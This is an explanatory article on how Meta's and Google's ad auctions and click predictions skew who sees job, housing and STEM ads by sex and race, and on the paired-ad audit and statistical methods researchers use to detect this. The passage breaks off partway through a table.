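# Discriminatory ad delivery in job, insurance and political advertising, and why limits on targeting do not remove it

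## How does an online ad reach one person and not another?

A company that buys an ad on Facebook or Instagram describes the people it wants to reach. Meta, which owns both platforms, then picks which of those people see the ad, one screen at a time. Researchers call it discriminatory ad delivery when this second step splits people along lines such as sex or race. For instance, an employer may ask for all adults near a city, while the platform shows the job mostly to men. Audits have documented such splits mainly for job ads. The evidence for insurance ads is much thinner, and for political ads the most important split is by party.

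*Ad targeting* is the advertiser's choice of who may see an ad. *Ad delivery* is the platform's choice of who, among those people, actually sees it. The *eligible audience* is everyone who fits the targeting, and the *actual audience* is everyone who sees the ad at least once. Meta's 2023 white paper on its ad system, *Toward fairness in personalized ads*, also separates targeting from delivery.

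An ad may reach only a very small share of the people eligible to see it. For *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), Imana, Shen and colleagues ran test ads for a day at $20 each, aimed at lists of 30,000 people. The average ad appeared about 1,500 times. Even if nobody saw it twice, about 95% of the people on the list never saw it, and the advertiser had no say in who did.

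### What the advertiser chooses

Suppose a warehouse near Columbus, Ohio, wants to hire packers through a Facebook ad. Under Meta's process, the warehouse first uploads the ad's headline, text and image, which advertisers call the "creative", along with a link to the application page.

Next comes the audience. According to Meta's *Audiences Overview*, a guide for developers, advertisers can go about this in a specific or a broad way. The broad way is to set a few limits, such as a location, and leave Meta's delivery system to find the best people inside them. The specific way relies on tools such as these:

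- A Custom Audience, in the form that matters most here, is a list of named people. The advertiser uploads e-mail addresses, phone numbers or names, and Meta matches them to accounts. (Advertisers can also build one from visitors to a website or users of an app.)
- A Lookalike Audience starts from such a list and consists of other users who resemble the people on it.

The warehouse has less freedom than a shoe shop would, because it is advertising a job. Since December 2019, Meta has required US employers to declare their job ads as belonging to a Special Ad Category, which restricts targeting. Under the current rules, set out in Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, a US job ad has to include all genders and all ages from 18 to 65 and over. Its location has to cover a radius of at least 15 miles, and the advertiser can pick interests only from an approved list. The advertiser cannot use Lookalike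 Audiences but can use Custom Audiences, subject to an eligibility check. The warehouse therefore cannot ask for young men. It targets every adult within 15 miles of the city, which is about as neutral as targeting can be.

The warehouse also has to state what it wants from the people who see the ad. It can ask for views, clicks, or conversions, which are completed actions such as submitted applications. According to Meta's *Bidding overview*, the company uses this goal to decide who gets the ad, so an advertiser who asks for app installs gets people who are likely to install apps. If the warehouse asks for clicks, Meta will look for people who are likely to click, whether or not they would make good packers.

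Finally, the warehouse sets a budget, by the day or for the whole campaign, and Meta usually does the bidding. Meta's *Bid Strategy* describes the automatic option, in which the company raises the bid as needed to get results at the lowest cost, and some ways to limit it. With a bid cap, Meta still bids automatically but never goes above a limit the advertiser sets. With a cost cap, the advertiser sets a target cost per result, which Meta tries to meet but does not guarantee. The ad then goes through a review, after which the warehouse has little left to do.

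### What the platform decides

Somebody in Columbus is scrolling through Facebook and is about to reach a spot where an ad will go. Meta gathers the ads whose targeting includes that person, narrows them down, and holds an auction among the ones that remain. The ad with the highest total value gets the spot. Meta has published the formula:

> total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

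The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a particular person will do what the advertiser wants. Meta calculates it with machine learning models that use the person's behavior on and off Facebook, the content of the ad, the time of day, and past interactions between people and ads. Multiplying the bid per click by the chance of a click gives the expected value to the advertiser of showing the ad to that person once. The quality score comes from separate predictions and reflects, among other things, how often people hide the ad and whether it uses sensational language.

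*Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), a paper by engineers and researchers at Meta, gives the formula in a shorter form, as advertiser bid plus quality bid. The two versions are compatible, because "advertiser bid" here means the value of showing the ad once and must therefore already include the predicted action rate.

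According to Imana and colleagues, the warehouse can see or control very little of this. They write that Meta's machine learning controls every value in the formula and that advertisers have no access to any of them. That is slightly too strong for the bid, which an advertiser can cap. An advertiser can also influence the quality score indirectly by making a less irritating ad. But the estimated action rate is entirely Meta's, and it is the term that depends most directly on who is looking at the screen.

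Suppose a warehouse bids $10 per click on a job ad with a quality score of zero, and the best rival ad is worth $0.19 for each of two people. Meta's model predicts a 2.0% chance that the first person will click on the job ad. Showing it to that person is worth $10 × 0.020 = $0.20, so the warehouse wins. The second person's predicted chance is 1.8%, which makes the job ad worth $0.18, so that person sees the rival's ad. The warehouse chose neither outcome, because both people fit its targeting equally well and Meta doesn't tell it their predicted click rates. The second person could still find the job in Meta's public Ad Library, but only by looking there.

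The two people differ by only two expected clicks in a thousand, but one ad takes the whole spot, so the first person sees the job ad and the second does not. The cut-off in this example is an expected click rate of 1.9%, and it moves with the competition. If the rival ad were worth $0.17, both people would have seen the job ad, and at $0.21 neither would have. A higher bid lowers the cut-off. At $11 per click, showing the ad to the second person is worth $0.198, and the warehouse wins both auctions.

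In real auctions, the rivals and the predictions keep changing, so a person at 1.8% will sometimes see the job ad. But if one group's predictions are slightly lower than another's, its members will miss the ad somewhat more often, and over thousands of auctions this changes the make-up of the audience. This can happen whether or not the predictions are accurate, and even if no one targets by sex or age. Meta's *A new system to help ensure ads are delivered fairly* (2023) acknowledges that people's interests and activity can affect which demographic groups get an ad even when the advertiser cannot target by gender, age or zip code.

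Meta also applies a "pacing multiplier" that speeds an ad up or slows it down so that the budget does not run out too early or too late. For housing, job and credit ads in the United States, it also adjusts bids through its Variance Reduction System (VRS), which is meant to bring the actual audience closer to the eligible one by sex and estimated race. Ali, Sapiezynski and their co-authors point out in *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), a study of ad delivery on Facebook, that platforms generally try not to show a person several ads from the same advertiser in quick succession.

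Ad delivery systems are designed to sort people by their likely response. In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025), Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, most of whom work for Meta, examined 181,890 tests in which advertisers compared versions of a campaign on randomly separated groups of users. Random assignment should have made the groups alike, but the people who saw each version often differed in their characteristics. The researchers call this intentional, because it lets an advertiser learn how a campaign would perform in normal use. That is reasonable for a shoe shop, but it becomes a problem when the ad is for a job.

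Like Meta, Google ranks ads on its Display Network by bids, campaign goals and a quality score, according to Google's *About the Display Network ad auction*.

### Counting who saw an ad

An *impression* is one showing of an ad to one person, and *reach* is the number of different people who saw it. Ebadolahi (2025) points out in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* that an ad with 1,000 impressions might have a reach of one, if the same person saw it every time.

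The choice of measure can completely hide an imbalance. Imana and colleagues give the example of an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times. The split is even by impressions, but the audience is 99% male by reach. Reach seems the better measure for a job ad, because a woman gains nothing from seeing the same vacancy a hundredth time, while women who never see it lose the chance to apply. Ali, Sapiezynski and their co-authors calculate the make-up of an audience from reach, while Meta's VRS uses impressions, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

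*Skew* is the difference in group make-up between the people who saw an ad and a stated comparison group. If 60% of the people who saw the warehouse's ad are men, the skew is ten percentage points when men make up half of the eligible audience and zero when they make up 60% of it. Auditors who cannot observe the eligible audience directly often compare the audiences of two ads instead.

The warehouse could notice some of this itself. Meta gives advertisers a breakdown of results by age, gender and location, though not by race. But the warehouse could do little to correct an imbalance between men and women, because the rule that stops an employer from aiming a job ad at men also stops it from aiming a second ad at women.

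### When skew becomes a legal matter

Skewed delivery does not by itself break the law. Anti-discrimination law protects people on the basis of particular traits, known as *protected characteristics*, and only in particular areas of life. In the United States those areas include advertising for jobs, housing and credit. Ali, Sapiezynski and their co-authors therefore ran most of their test ads on subjects such as entertainment and lifestyle, where a skewed audience has no legal significance. The protected characteristics vary by law. Meta compiled a list from major US federal and state laws that includes race, sex and age, but also smoking, credit history and political affiliation.

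US lawyers distinguish two main forms of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, as when an employer tells a platform to leave women out. *Disparate impact* means a neutral-looking rule has unequal effects without an adequate justification. For example, a minimum height for warehouse staff would exclude far more women than men, and the employer would have to show that the work requires it. European law has similar concepts, called direct and indirect discrimination.

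Suppose the second person in the auction above, the one at 1.8%, is a woman. If Meta's model took her sex as an input and lowered the prediction because of it, that would look like disparate treatment. If the model had no information about her sex and had only learned that people with her browsing habits seldom click on warehouse jobs, the case would look more like disparate impact, and the dispute would be over whether the practice was justified. The two are hard to separate because browsing habits can serve as a *proxy*, data that correlates with a protected characteristic closely enough to stand in for it.

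Ebadolahi, writing for the advocacy group Upturn, argues that platforms' ad tools have repeatedly perpetuated unlawful discrimination, whatever the advertisers intended. Ali, Sapiezynski and their co-authors say only that skewed delivery of job, housing and credit ads "might violate" the law. The more cautious wording fits the evidence better. An outside audit can establish who saw an ad, but a finding of disparate treatment depends on why the platform treated people differently, and one of disparate impact on whether it had a good enough reason.

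## How can an outsider tell that the platform caused the skew?

Suppose the warehouse near Columbus opens its delivery report and finds that 60% of the people who saw its ad were men. Meta's predictions might be responsible, but so might several other things. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, sort the possible causes into four groups:

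- The advertiser may have targeted more men than women.
- The platform's algorithm may favor men. It might do so because men respond more to the picture in the ad, or because more of the people with suitable work experience are men.
- The advertiser's goal, such as clicks, may favor whichever group responds more.
- More men may have been online that day, or rival advertisers may have been paying more to reach women.

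An auditor who suspects that the platform's algorithm caused the skew has to rule out the other possible causes without seeing the platform's code, its user data or rival advertisers' bids.

### Watching from the user's side

Early auditors looked at the ads users saw. Sweeney (2013), in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, studied ads for Instant Checkmate, a company that sells public records. When someone searched for a person's name, Google sometimes showed an Instant Checkmate ad containing that name. Some were neutral, while others asked whether the person had been arrested.

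Sweeney took 63 first names, nearly all from earlier research on names given mainly to Black or mainly to white babies, and then used web searches to find 2,184 full names of real people with those first names. In the fall of 2012, Sweeney searched for each full name on Google.com and on Reuters.com, where Google also supplied the ads, and cleared the browser's cookies each time.

On Reuters.com, Instant Checkmate ads appeared for 488 Black-identifying names and 638 white-identifying names. The word "arrest" appeared in 291 of the ads for Black-identifying names (60%) and 308 of those for white-identifying names (48%). A gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. On Google.com, 92% of the company's ads for Black-identifying names suggested an arrest, against 80% for white-identifying names. The gap in how often the company's ads appeared there was larger. Black-identifying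 names made up 38% of the sample but drew 366 of the 432 ads (85%).

The race at issue here is that of the person searched for, who might never see the ad, so the harm differs from missing a job ad. The study also could not show who was responsible. Lecture slides from Data Responsibly list three explanations that Sweeney considered. Instant Checkmate might have chosen the arrest ads for Black-identifying names, Google's system might have been explicitly biased, or searchers might have clicked on arrest ads more often when the name sounded Black, which led Google's system to show more of them for those names. Someone looking at the search page can't check Instant Checkmate's claim that it gave Google the same ad text for groups of last names, not first names.

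In *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014) used software in place of human users. Their program, AdFisher, ran 1,000 automated browsers and set half to "male" and half to "female" on Google's Ad Settings page. All the browsers visited the same 100 employment websites, then collected the ads that Google showed on the *Times of India* site.

In May 2014, two ads from a career-coaching service for jobs paying over $200,000 appeared 1,852 times in browsers set to male and 318 times in browsers set to female. Without guessing in advance which ads would differ, the researchers trained a model on the ads that 900 of the browsers had received. It identified the gender setting of the other 100 with 93% accuracy. When the researchers shuffled the gender labels at random a million times, the shuffled data almost never gave a result that good.

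This design rules out more explanations than Sweeney's does. No real users' careers or tastes could affect the ads, and AdFisher compared only browsers that ran at the same time, so the gender setting must have caused the difference. But Datta and colleagues could not say who had acted on the setting. The coaching service might have asked for men, which Google's policies allowed. Google's system might have predicted that men would click more, or other advertisers might have outbid the service for women. When the researchers repeated the experiment that July, the coaching ads appeared only 48 times. All of them went to browsers set to male, but the overall difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant.

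### Buying the ads instead

Auditors can remove the doubt about targeting by placing the ads themselves, because they then know exactly who was eligible to see them. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and their co-authors did this, and also ran ads in groups and compared them with each other. This method, called a *paired-ad audit*, needs only the tools that Facebook or LinkedIn gives any paying customer.

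The auditor starts with a list of people, often taken from North Carolina's public voter records because they include each voter's name, address, race, gender and age. To study gender, the auditor picks roughly equal numbers of men and women, then uploads the list as a Custom Audience, which LinkedIn calls a "Matched Audience".

The auditor then creates two ads that differ in one respect, such as the job on offer. Both ads target the whole list, start at the same time, and have the same budget, goal and bidding method. In their 2021 audit, Imana and colleagues spent up to $50 on each ad and ran it for at most a day.

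Finally, the auditor compares the two audiences in the platform's delivery report. Suppose women make up 55% of the people on the list who are online that day. If the algorithm treats the sexes alike, both ads' audiences should be about 55% women. The auditor never learns this figure but doesn't need it, because the two audiences should match whatever it is. If one audience is 60% women and the other is 45%, the time of day can't be the reason, because both ads ran at the same time.

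Real differences in qualifications could still explain such a gap if the two jobs need different skills, so Imana and colleagues used pairs of jobs with similar requirements. An auditor can also run the same ad with and without a particular part of the delivery system, as a later audit did with Meta's VRS.

Pairing controls less completely for competition from other advertisers. Suppose both test ads bid $10 per click, and the best rival ad is worth $0.19 for each man and $0.21 for each woman. If the platform predicts that 2.2% of people will click on the first ad, whatever their sex, that ad is worth $0.22 and wins every auction. If it predicts 2.0% for the second ad, again for both sexes, that ad is worth $0.20 and reaches only men. The audiences differ greatly even though the predictions for the test ads did not depend on sex. The skew still comes from the platform's scores and auction,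 but it would need a different remedy from skew caused by a model that underrates women's interest.

Data from inside Meta confirm that campaigns with matched settings often reach different audiences. Burtch and colleagues looked at 46,912 tests in which the compared campaigns had the same goal, target audience, budget and bids. They checked 86 characteristics of the people who saw each version and counted how often the groups differed by more than a common threshold for a meaningful gap. The difference exceeded that threshold in 14.4% of comparisons when advertisers asked for conversions, but in only 5.1% when they asked for awareness, where the algorithm selects less for likely responders. An audit that uses an awareness goal may therefore find less skew, and its result will be weak evidence about employers who pay for applications.

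### Reading race from a map

Facebook's delivery reports leave out race, so *Discrimination through optimization* used media markets, the groups of counties that receive the same local television stations, as a proxy. It chose voters so that the market a person lived in indicated their race.

| Media markets in the voter file | First list | Flipped list |
|---|---|---|
| Wilmington and Raleigh–Durham | 400,000 white voters | 400,000 Black voters |
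| Charlotte, Greensboro, Greenville–Spartanburg and Greenville–New Bern | 400,000 Black voters | 400,000 white voters |

With the first list, anyone who sees the ad in Raleigh must be a white voter, and anyone who sees it in Charlotte must be a Black voter. With the flipped list, the reverse is true.

The second list guards against regional differences. Suppose people in Raleigh, of any race, are more interested in warehouse work than people in Charlotte. The warehouse ad would then look skewed toward white users with the first list and toward Black users with the flipped list. If both lists show a skew toward the same race, region is a poor explanation.

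Some people travel or move, and about 10% of the ads went to users outside the chosen markets, whose race the auditors could not infer. This share was similar whatever the ad was about, so it probably did little to distort comparisons between ads.

LinkedIn doesn't report gender either, so Imana and colleagues used the same method with counties when they audited it. They took only men from one half of the state's counties and only women from the other half.

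### Is the gap larger than chance?

Two identical ads will rarely have identical audiences, so auditors need to know how large a gap chance alone would produce. The usual tool is a z-test for two proportions:

> z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of women in each ad's audience, n₁ and n₂ are the audience sizes, and p is the share of women in both audiences combined. The bottom of the fraction is the *standard error*, the typical size of a gap that arises by chance.

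Suppose each ad gets 1,000 impressions, and women receive 55% of them for the first ad and 45% for the second. The combined share is 50%, so the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.002), or about 0.022. The gap is 0.10, which makes z about 4.5. Auditors commonly call a result statistically significant when z is above 1.96, which chance alone would exceed in either direction about 5% of the time. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 100,000 times.

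The size of the gap an audit can detect depends heavily on how many impressions each ad gets. With 1,000 impressions per ad, a gap has to exceed about 4.4 percentage points to be statistically significant. With 340, the minimum in the 2021 audit, it has to exceed about 7.5 points, so a small audit can easily miss a moderate skew. With a million impressions per ad, a gap of 0.14 points would be significant, even though it would make little practical difference to job seekers.

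The formula also assumes that observations are independent, but repeated impressions to the same person are not. If each person in the example saw the ad four times, there were only 250 people in each audience. Using 250 instead of 1,000 cuts z from 4.5 to 2.2. At six showings each, z falls to about 1.8, which is no longer significant. Imana and colleagues, who counted impressions, acknowledge that only the platform can check independence, because only the platform knows who saw what. Counting reach instead of impressions removes this problem.

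Even ad showings to different people may not be fully independent observations. If the first few clicks happen to come from men, the platform may steer the rest of the campaign toward men, so chance early on can affect thousands of later showings. The best protection is to repeat the whole test on new people. Imana and colleagues ran each pair of ads on three separate audiences.

Auditors who make many comparisons also need a stricter threshold for statistical significance. On average, one in 20 tests will pass the 5% threshold by chance when there is no real skew. *Discrimination through optimization* used 99% confidence intervals, and its main comparisons remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

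### What a paired audit leaves open

A statistically significant result applies only to the ads the auditor ran. Ali, Sapiezynski and their co-authors say they can't tell how job or housing ads in general reach people. The 2021 audit covered only three kinds of job. A few pairs of ads are enough to prove that a platform's system can skew a job ad, but not to show how often it does so or how many people miss out.

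The lists are also imperfect. LinkedIn found accounts for only about 12% of the names that Imana and colleagues uploaded, so a list of 954,714 voters became an audience of about 113,000. Facebook did not report a match rate. If Facebook matched more women than men, a list with equal numbers of each would produce an unbalanced eligible audience. This barely affects the comparison between two ads, since both have the same eligible audience. But if 60% of the people who saw a single ad were women, a researcher cannot safely report a ten-point skew from an assumed 50%.

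The audits also cover few groups. About 93% of the people in the North Carolina file used for the 2019 study had reported their race as Black or white, and the auditors left out everyone else. A platform could therefore treat Asian or Hispanic users very differently and these audits would not detect it. The auditors also had to treat gender as binary.

Auditors have no independent count of who saw an ad. All their delivery figures come from the platform they are auditing, and they can study only the breakdowns it chooses to offer. Automated browsers like those in the Google study provide a partial check, but most platforms forbid fake accounts, and a browser with no real history may not receive the ads that a real person would.

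### Guessing race from names and addresses

Only a few US states include race in their public voter files. Elsewhere, an auditor could estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname with the racial make-up of their area. BISG gives a probability for each race. To build a list for an ad, the auditor has to turn these probabilities into a single label, for instance by labeling someone Black if their probability of being Black is above 50%.

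These labels are often wrong. In *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) applied BISG to 100,000 North Carolina voters whose race they knew. At the 50% threshold, 47% of the people labeled Black were white, and another 3% belonged to other groups. The white label was more accurate, but 14% of the people labeled white were Black.

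Errors on this scale can hide a skew. Imana and colleagues give the example of an ad that reaches 8.7% of the Black people and 11.3% of the white people on a list, while a comparison ad reaches 10% of both. If the list is balanced by true race, Black people make up 43.5% of the first ad's audience and 50% of the second's, a gap of 6.5 points. If the auditor instead builds the list from BISG labels with the error rates above, half of the people labeled Black are not Black, and most of them receive the ad at the higher rate. The measured gap shrinks to about 2.2 points. On a list of 10,000 people, the z-statistic falls from 2.9 to 1.0, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that there was no evidence of skew.

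Imana and colleagues prove that, in their model, errors of this kind always shrink a real skew and never create one where none exists. The proof assumes that the platform's algorithm responds to people's true race and is unaffected by how BISG would label them. This may not hold if, for example, the algorithm responds mainly to neighborhood. A white person in a mostly Black area, whom BISG may label Black, would then get the same ads as their Black neighbors, and the BISG labels could show as much skew as true race does, or more. The researchers argue that Meta's detailed behavioral data probably track true race more closely than BISG does, which is plausible, but they leave the alternative to future work.

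They also propose a way to correct for wrong race labels. The auditor knows how many people labeled Black and how many labeled white saw the first ad, and has an estimate of how often each label is wrong. This gives two equations, which the auditor can solve for the basic rate of delivery and the strength of the skew. From these, the auditor estimates how many people of each true race saw the ad and uses those estimates in the z-test.

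In simulations with a list of 10,000 people and about 650 views per ad, the uncorrected test, using the raw labels, missed cases in which Black people's chance of seeing the ad was roughly 8% to 26% below the neutral rate. The corrected test detected them. But the correction scales up a small observed gap, which also scales up chance variation, and the test doesn't account for that. It could therefore report skew that isn't there more often than its nominal 5% error rate implies. Imana and colleagues acknowledge that they model only the expected error, not its variance, and they have not tried the method on real ads. Until someone does, a larger list and a stricter threshold for the labels are safer. Raising the threshold from 50% to 70% cut the share of white people among those labeled Black from 47% to 38%, though it also left fewer people to put on the list.

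### Asking the platform for its data

Better data would settle many of these questions, and researchers can now request it under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act. The article applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can apply for data that these companies don't publish, under detailed rules that took effect on October 29, 2025. They apply to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, which checks their independence, research plan and data security before sending the company a formal request.

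The research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, which include harm to the right to non-discrimination. Under the detailed rules, researchers may request, for example, data on ad targeting and profiling, and the results of platforms' own A/B tests. With records of who saw which ad, an auditor could count people instead of impressions and study thousands of real job ads. If the auditor also had the estimated action rates, they could see whether the predictions differed by sex or whether rival bids had produced the gap.

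A company can ask the regulator to amend a request if it doesn't have the data, or if handing them over would seriously endanger its security or trade secrets. The first ground matters for race because a platform that never recorded its users' ethnicity has no such data to hand over. Researchers would still have to infer it, which introduces errors. The law also doesn't help much with ads shown to Americans, who are the subjects of most audits so far.

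## What skews an ad when the advertiser targets everyone?

An ad open to every adult can still reach mostly men, for two main reasons. Other advertisers may pay more to reach women, so a modest bid wins more auctions for men. Or the platform may predict that men are more likely to click. The auction can then turn a small difference in price or predicted clicks into a large difference in who sees the ad.

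### Women can cost more to reach

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, studied an ad for a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and math (STEM). The ad had a picture and the words "Information about STEM careers". It ran on Facebook in 191 countries and targeted men and women over 18 in each. The advertiser first bid at most $0.20 per click, then raised the bid in 29 countries where the ad had too few viewers.

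Men received 28% more impressions than women, about 2.5 million compared with 2.0 million. The gap was smallest among people aged 18 to 24, at 15%, and largest among those aged 35 to 44, at 45%. Women who saw the ad tended to see it more times than men did, so the gap in the number of people reached was probably wider.

Women clicked on 0.167% of the STEM ads they were shown and men on 0.131%, averaged across the campaigns, so men's click rates don't explain why the ads reached more men. Women were not scarce on Facebook either, where they made up 54% of US users. Lambrecht and Tucker also checked whether the gap in delivery was larger in countries where fewer women work or go to school, and found no consistent pattern.

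They think the most likely cause is competition from other advertisers. Women control much of household spending, and in data from one online retailer, women who clicked on an ad were more likely than men to put something in their shopping cart. A shop may therefore bid more to show an ad to a woman. The bids Facebook suggested to advertisers at the time were about 5 cents higher for women, on an average of 45 cents, and the difference was concentrated among women aged 25 to 44. A careers website that bids the same amount for everyone will lose more of the auctions for those women.

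The website paid almost exactly the same per click for both sexes, $0.12086 for men and $0.12087 for women, which seems to contradict this. A thousandth of a cent is surely too little to matter, although Tucker told Scientific American, for *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men*, that such differences can add up. The paper also gives a better explanation, which is that these averages cover only the auctions the ad won. If it lost the expensive auctions for women, their cost never entered the average. Women also clicked more often, so the same price per click meant a higher price per impression. The published totals imply roughly 21 cents per thousand impressions for women and 17 cents for men.

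The evidence for the price explanation is indirect, because Lambrecht and Tucker could not see rival bids or Facebook's predictions. They call it "suggestive rather than conclusive". Their click rates also come only from people who saw the ad. If Facebook showed it to a smaller, keener group of women, those women would click more often than men even if women in general were no more interested. Men and women in a survey of 152 Americans rated themselves about equally likely to click, which is somewhat reassuring, but Facebook's model could still have underrated women's interest.

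Results from other platforms are mixed. Lambrecht and Tucker ran similar ads in the United States on Google's display network, Instagram and Twitter, and men received more impressions on all three. On Instagram, women received about one impression in seven, but men clicked at more than twice the rate of women, so accurate predictions might explain part of the gap. On Twitter, the spending works out to 59 cents per thousand impressions for women and 71 cents for men, which fits the price explanation poorly.

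In *STEM and teens*, Cecere, Jean and colleagues (2019) studied a STEM ad aimed at high-school students on social media. Girls received on average 24 fewer impressions than boys, although the two groups cost the same, so the researchers reached a different conclusion, that cost cannot explain the gap. If "cost" means the price of the ads that appeared, it again leaves out the auctions the ad lost.

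In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and their co-authors changed only the advertiser's budget. They ran the same Facebook ad several times at each of six daily budgets: $1, $2, $5, $10, $20 and $50. The audience went from over 55% men at the lowest budgets to under 45% men at the highest. The pattern held whether they targeted all US adults or lists made from random phone numbers.

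With a small budget, Facebook has to buy cheap impressions, and in this test those went disproportionately to men. With more money, it could afford more of the impressions shown to women. A larger budget also lets Facebook reach less likely clickers after the likeliest ones, so rivals' bids may not explain the whole shift. Whatever the cause, two employers could run the same job ad with the same targeting, and the one with the smaller budget might reach a smaller share of women.

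### The picture matters more than the words

Ali, Sapiezynski and their co-authors advertised a bodybuilding site and a cosmetics site to US adults of both sexes. On average, the bodybuilding ad's audience was over 75% men and the cosmetics ad's was over 90% women. Price cannot explain this difference, because the two ads had the same budget and ran at the same time.

The researchers then removed the picture, headline and text from each ad, leaving only a link to the site. In this form, the bodybuilding ad's audience was 48% men and the cosmetics ad's was 40%. Restoring the headline and text changed little, but restoring the picture brought back the whole skew.

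The text still had some influence. When the researchers paired the bodybuilding picture with the cosmetics text, the audience was split almost evenly between men and women. The ad with the cosmetics picture and the bodybuilding text still went mainly to women.

The audiences differed from the start, before Facebook had much viewer behavior to learn from, which suggests that early clicks did not steer each campaign toward one sex. In another run, the researchers swapped the two pictures after six and a half hours. Within an hour the proportions of men and women had reversed, while the click rates of men and women had not changed significantly. Clicks are rare, so this comparison could miss a modest change in behavior, but the next experiment did not depend on clicks.

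### Pictures that nobody could see

Many image files store a transparency value for each pixel. If an image is 98% transparent, the file still contains the picture, but on a white background a person sees only a white square. Ali, Sapiezynski and their co-authors used nearly transparent images to find out whether software was sorting the ads.

The researchers chose five pictures likely to appeal to men and five likely to appeal to women, and made a nearly invisible copy of each. They ran all 20 alongside five blank white images, with the same text, link and bidding. They had found that when an advertiser asked for clicks, Facebook boosted the contrast of the nearly invisible images until people could see them. When the advertiser asked for reach, the images stayed white, which the researchers confirmed by showing the ads to themselves.

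When the target was all US adults, the "masculine" pictures reached audiences of about 60% men and the "feminine" ones about 45%. The invisible copies produced nearly the same split as the visible originals. On the smaller phone-number lists the gap was narrower, 43% against 39%, but still too large to be explained by chance.

Viewers could not have caused this difference, because the "masculine" and "feminine" pictures all looked like white squares to them. Only the data in the image files differed, so Facebook's software must have analyzed that data and used the result to choose the audience. The researchers do not know exactly how the software detected the pictures. It might have ignored the transparency, or it might have found faint traces of the picture in the nearly white square.

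The experiment rules out reactions to these particular ads as the cause of the skew, but not reactions to earlier ads. Facebook's models learn from past responses to ads, and may have learned to associate certain kinds of picture with clicks from men.

### Jobs and homes

Ali, Sapiezynski and their co-authors next tested ads of the kind that discrimination law covers. They advertised 11 types of job, from lawyer and nurse to janitor and lumberjack, and linked each ad to real vacancies. They made five ads for each job, showing a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman or nobody. All 55 ads ran for 24 hours, targeted the same audience and used the same bidding method.

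Some of the resulting audiences were very lopsided:

- The lumber ads reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white.
- The supermarket cashier ads reached an audience that was 85% female.
- The taxi ads reached an audience that was 75% Black.
- The janitor ads reached an audience that was over 65% female and over 75% Black.

Rivals' prices alone cannot explain differences like these, because all the ads were competing for the same people at the same time.

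The figures for sex are more reliable than those for race. The researchers did not repeat the job ads with a flipped voter list, so a regional difference in interest could look like a racial one. Region seems unlikely to explain the whole gap between the audiences for the lumber ads (28% Black) and the taxi ads (75% Black), but it may explain some of it.

They did use both lists for the housing ads, which offered cheap or luxury homes to rent or buy. The audience was about 51% Black for the ads for cheap houses to buy and about 73% Black for the ads for luxury rentals. The audiences differed little by sex.

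The researchers also ran a neutral ad that simply linked to Google. Its audience had about the same racial make-up as the audience for luxury rentals, so the results don't show that Facebook was steering those rentals toward Black users. The ads for cheap houses for sale had the unusual audience, with more white people than the neutral ad's.

The researchers can't say which features of the ads caused these differences. They built each ad the way an employer or landlord might, with its own picture, text and link, so the ads differed in many ways at once.

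### Who is in the picture

The job ads also left open whether the person pictured in an ad affects who sees it. Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization*. They put 100 stock photos of Black and white people, evenly divided by race, sex and five age groups, into otherwise identical ads for a guide to careers in project management. They drew the audience from voter lists in Florida and North Carolina, again arranged so that a viewer's state revealed their race, and this time used flipped lists throughout.

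Photos of Black people reached audiences that were 74% Black on average, compared with 56% for photos of white people. But pictures of women did not go mainly to women, partly because Facebook showed pictures of younger women disproportionately to men over 55. Women made up 59% of the audience for pictures of children, a larger share than for pictures of any other age group.

Stock photos also differ in lighting, clothing and expression, and Facebook's software might have been responding to those. Kaplan and colleagues therefore used an image generator to create artificial faces, then changed the apparent race, sex or age of each while keeping nearly everything else the same. The control was imperfect, because turning a man into a woman also tended to widen the smile. Among users under 45, ads showing adult Black faces reached audiences that were 81% Black, while ads showing adult white faces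 reached audiences that were 50% Black.

The researchers then placed the artificial faces in ads for the same 11 types of job as the 2019 study. On average across the jobs, a Black face raised the Black share of the audience by 10.5 percentage points. For the lumber job, the audience was 55% Black when the picture showed a Black man and 28% Black when it showed a white man. The sex of the face had no significant effect, but the test could have missed a small one because it had only about 22,000 impressions spread over 88 ads.

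An employer that picks a stock photo of a white man may reach fewer Black job seekers without realizing it. A company that wants more Black applicants cannot target by race, but it can have some influence over who sees its ad by picturing a Black worker. When Gizmodo asked Meta about the findings, a spokesperson called them an industry-wide concern and said the company was building technology to address it.

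### How the auction enlarges a small gap

These results do not show how different Facebook's predictions for men and women were. An ad's audience can be 90% male without Facebook predicting that men are nine times as likely to click, because an auction does not allocate impressions in proportion to predicted interest.

Suppose a job ad targets equal numbers of men and women, who are online equally often. Because men are predicted to click on it more often, the ad is worth $0.20 for each chance to show it to a man and $0.18 for each chance to show it to a woman. The value of the best rival ad varies from auction to auction, spread evenly between $0.16 and $0.21.

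The job ad wins the auction for a man whenever the rival ad is worth less than $0.20, which is four of the five cents in the range, or 80% of auctions. It wins the auction for a woman only when the rival is worth less than $0.18, which is two of the five cents, or 40%. The ad therefore appears to men twice as often as to women, and men get two thirds of the impressions. If impressions had been split in proportion to predicted value, men would have got 53%.

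How much the gap grows depends on how closely the rivals' values are bunched around the job ad's own value:

| Value of the best rival (hypothetical) | Auctions won for men | Auctions won for women | Men's share of impressions |
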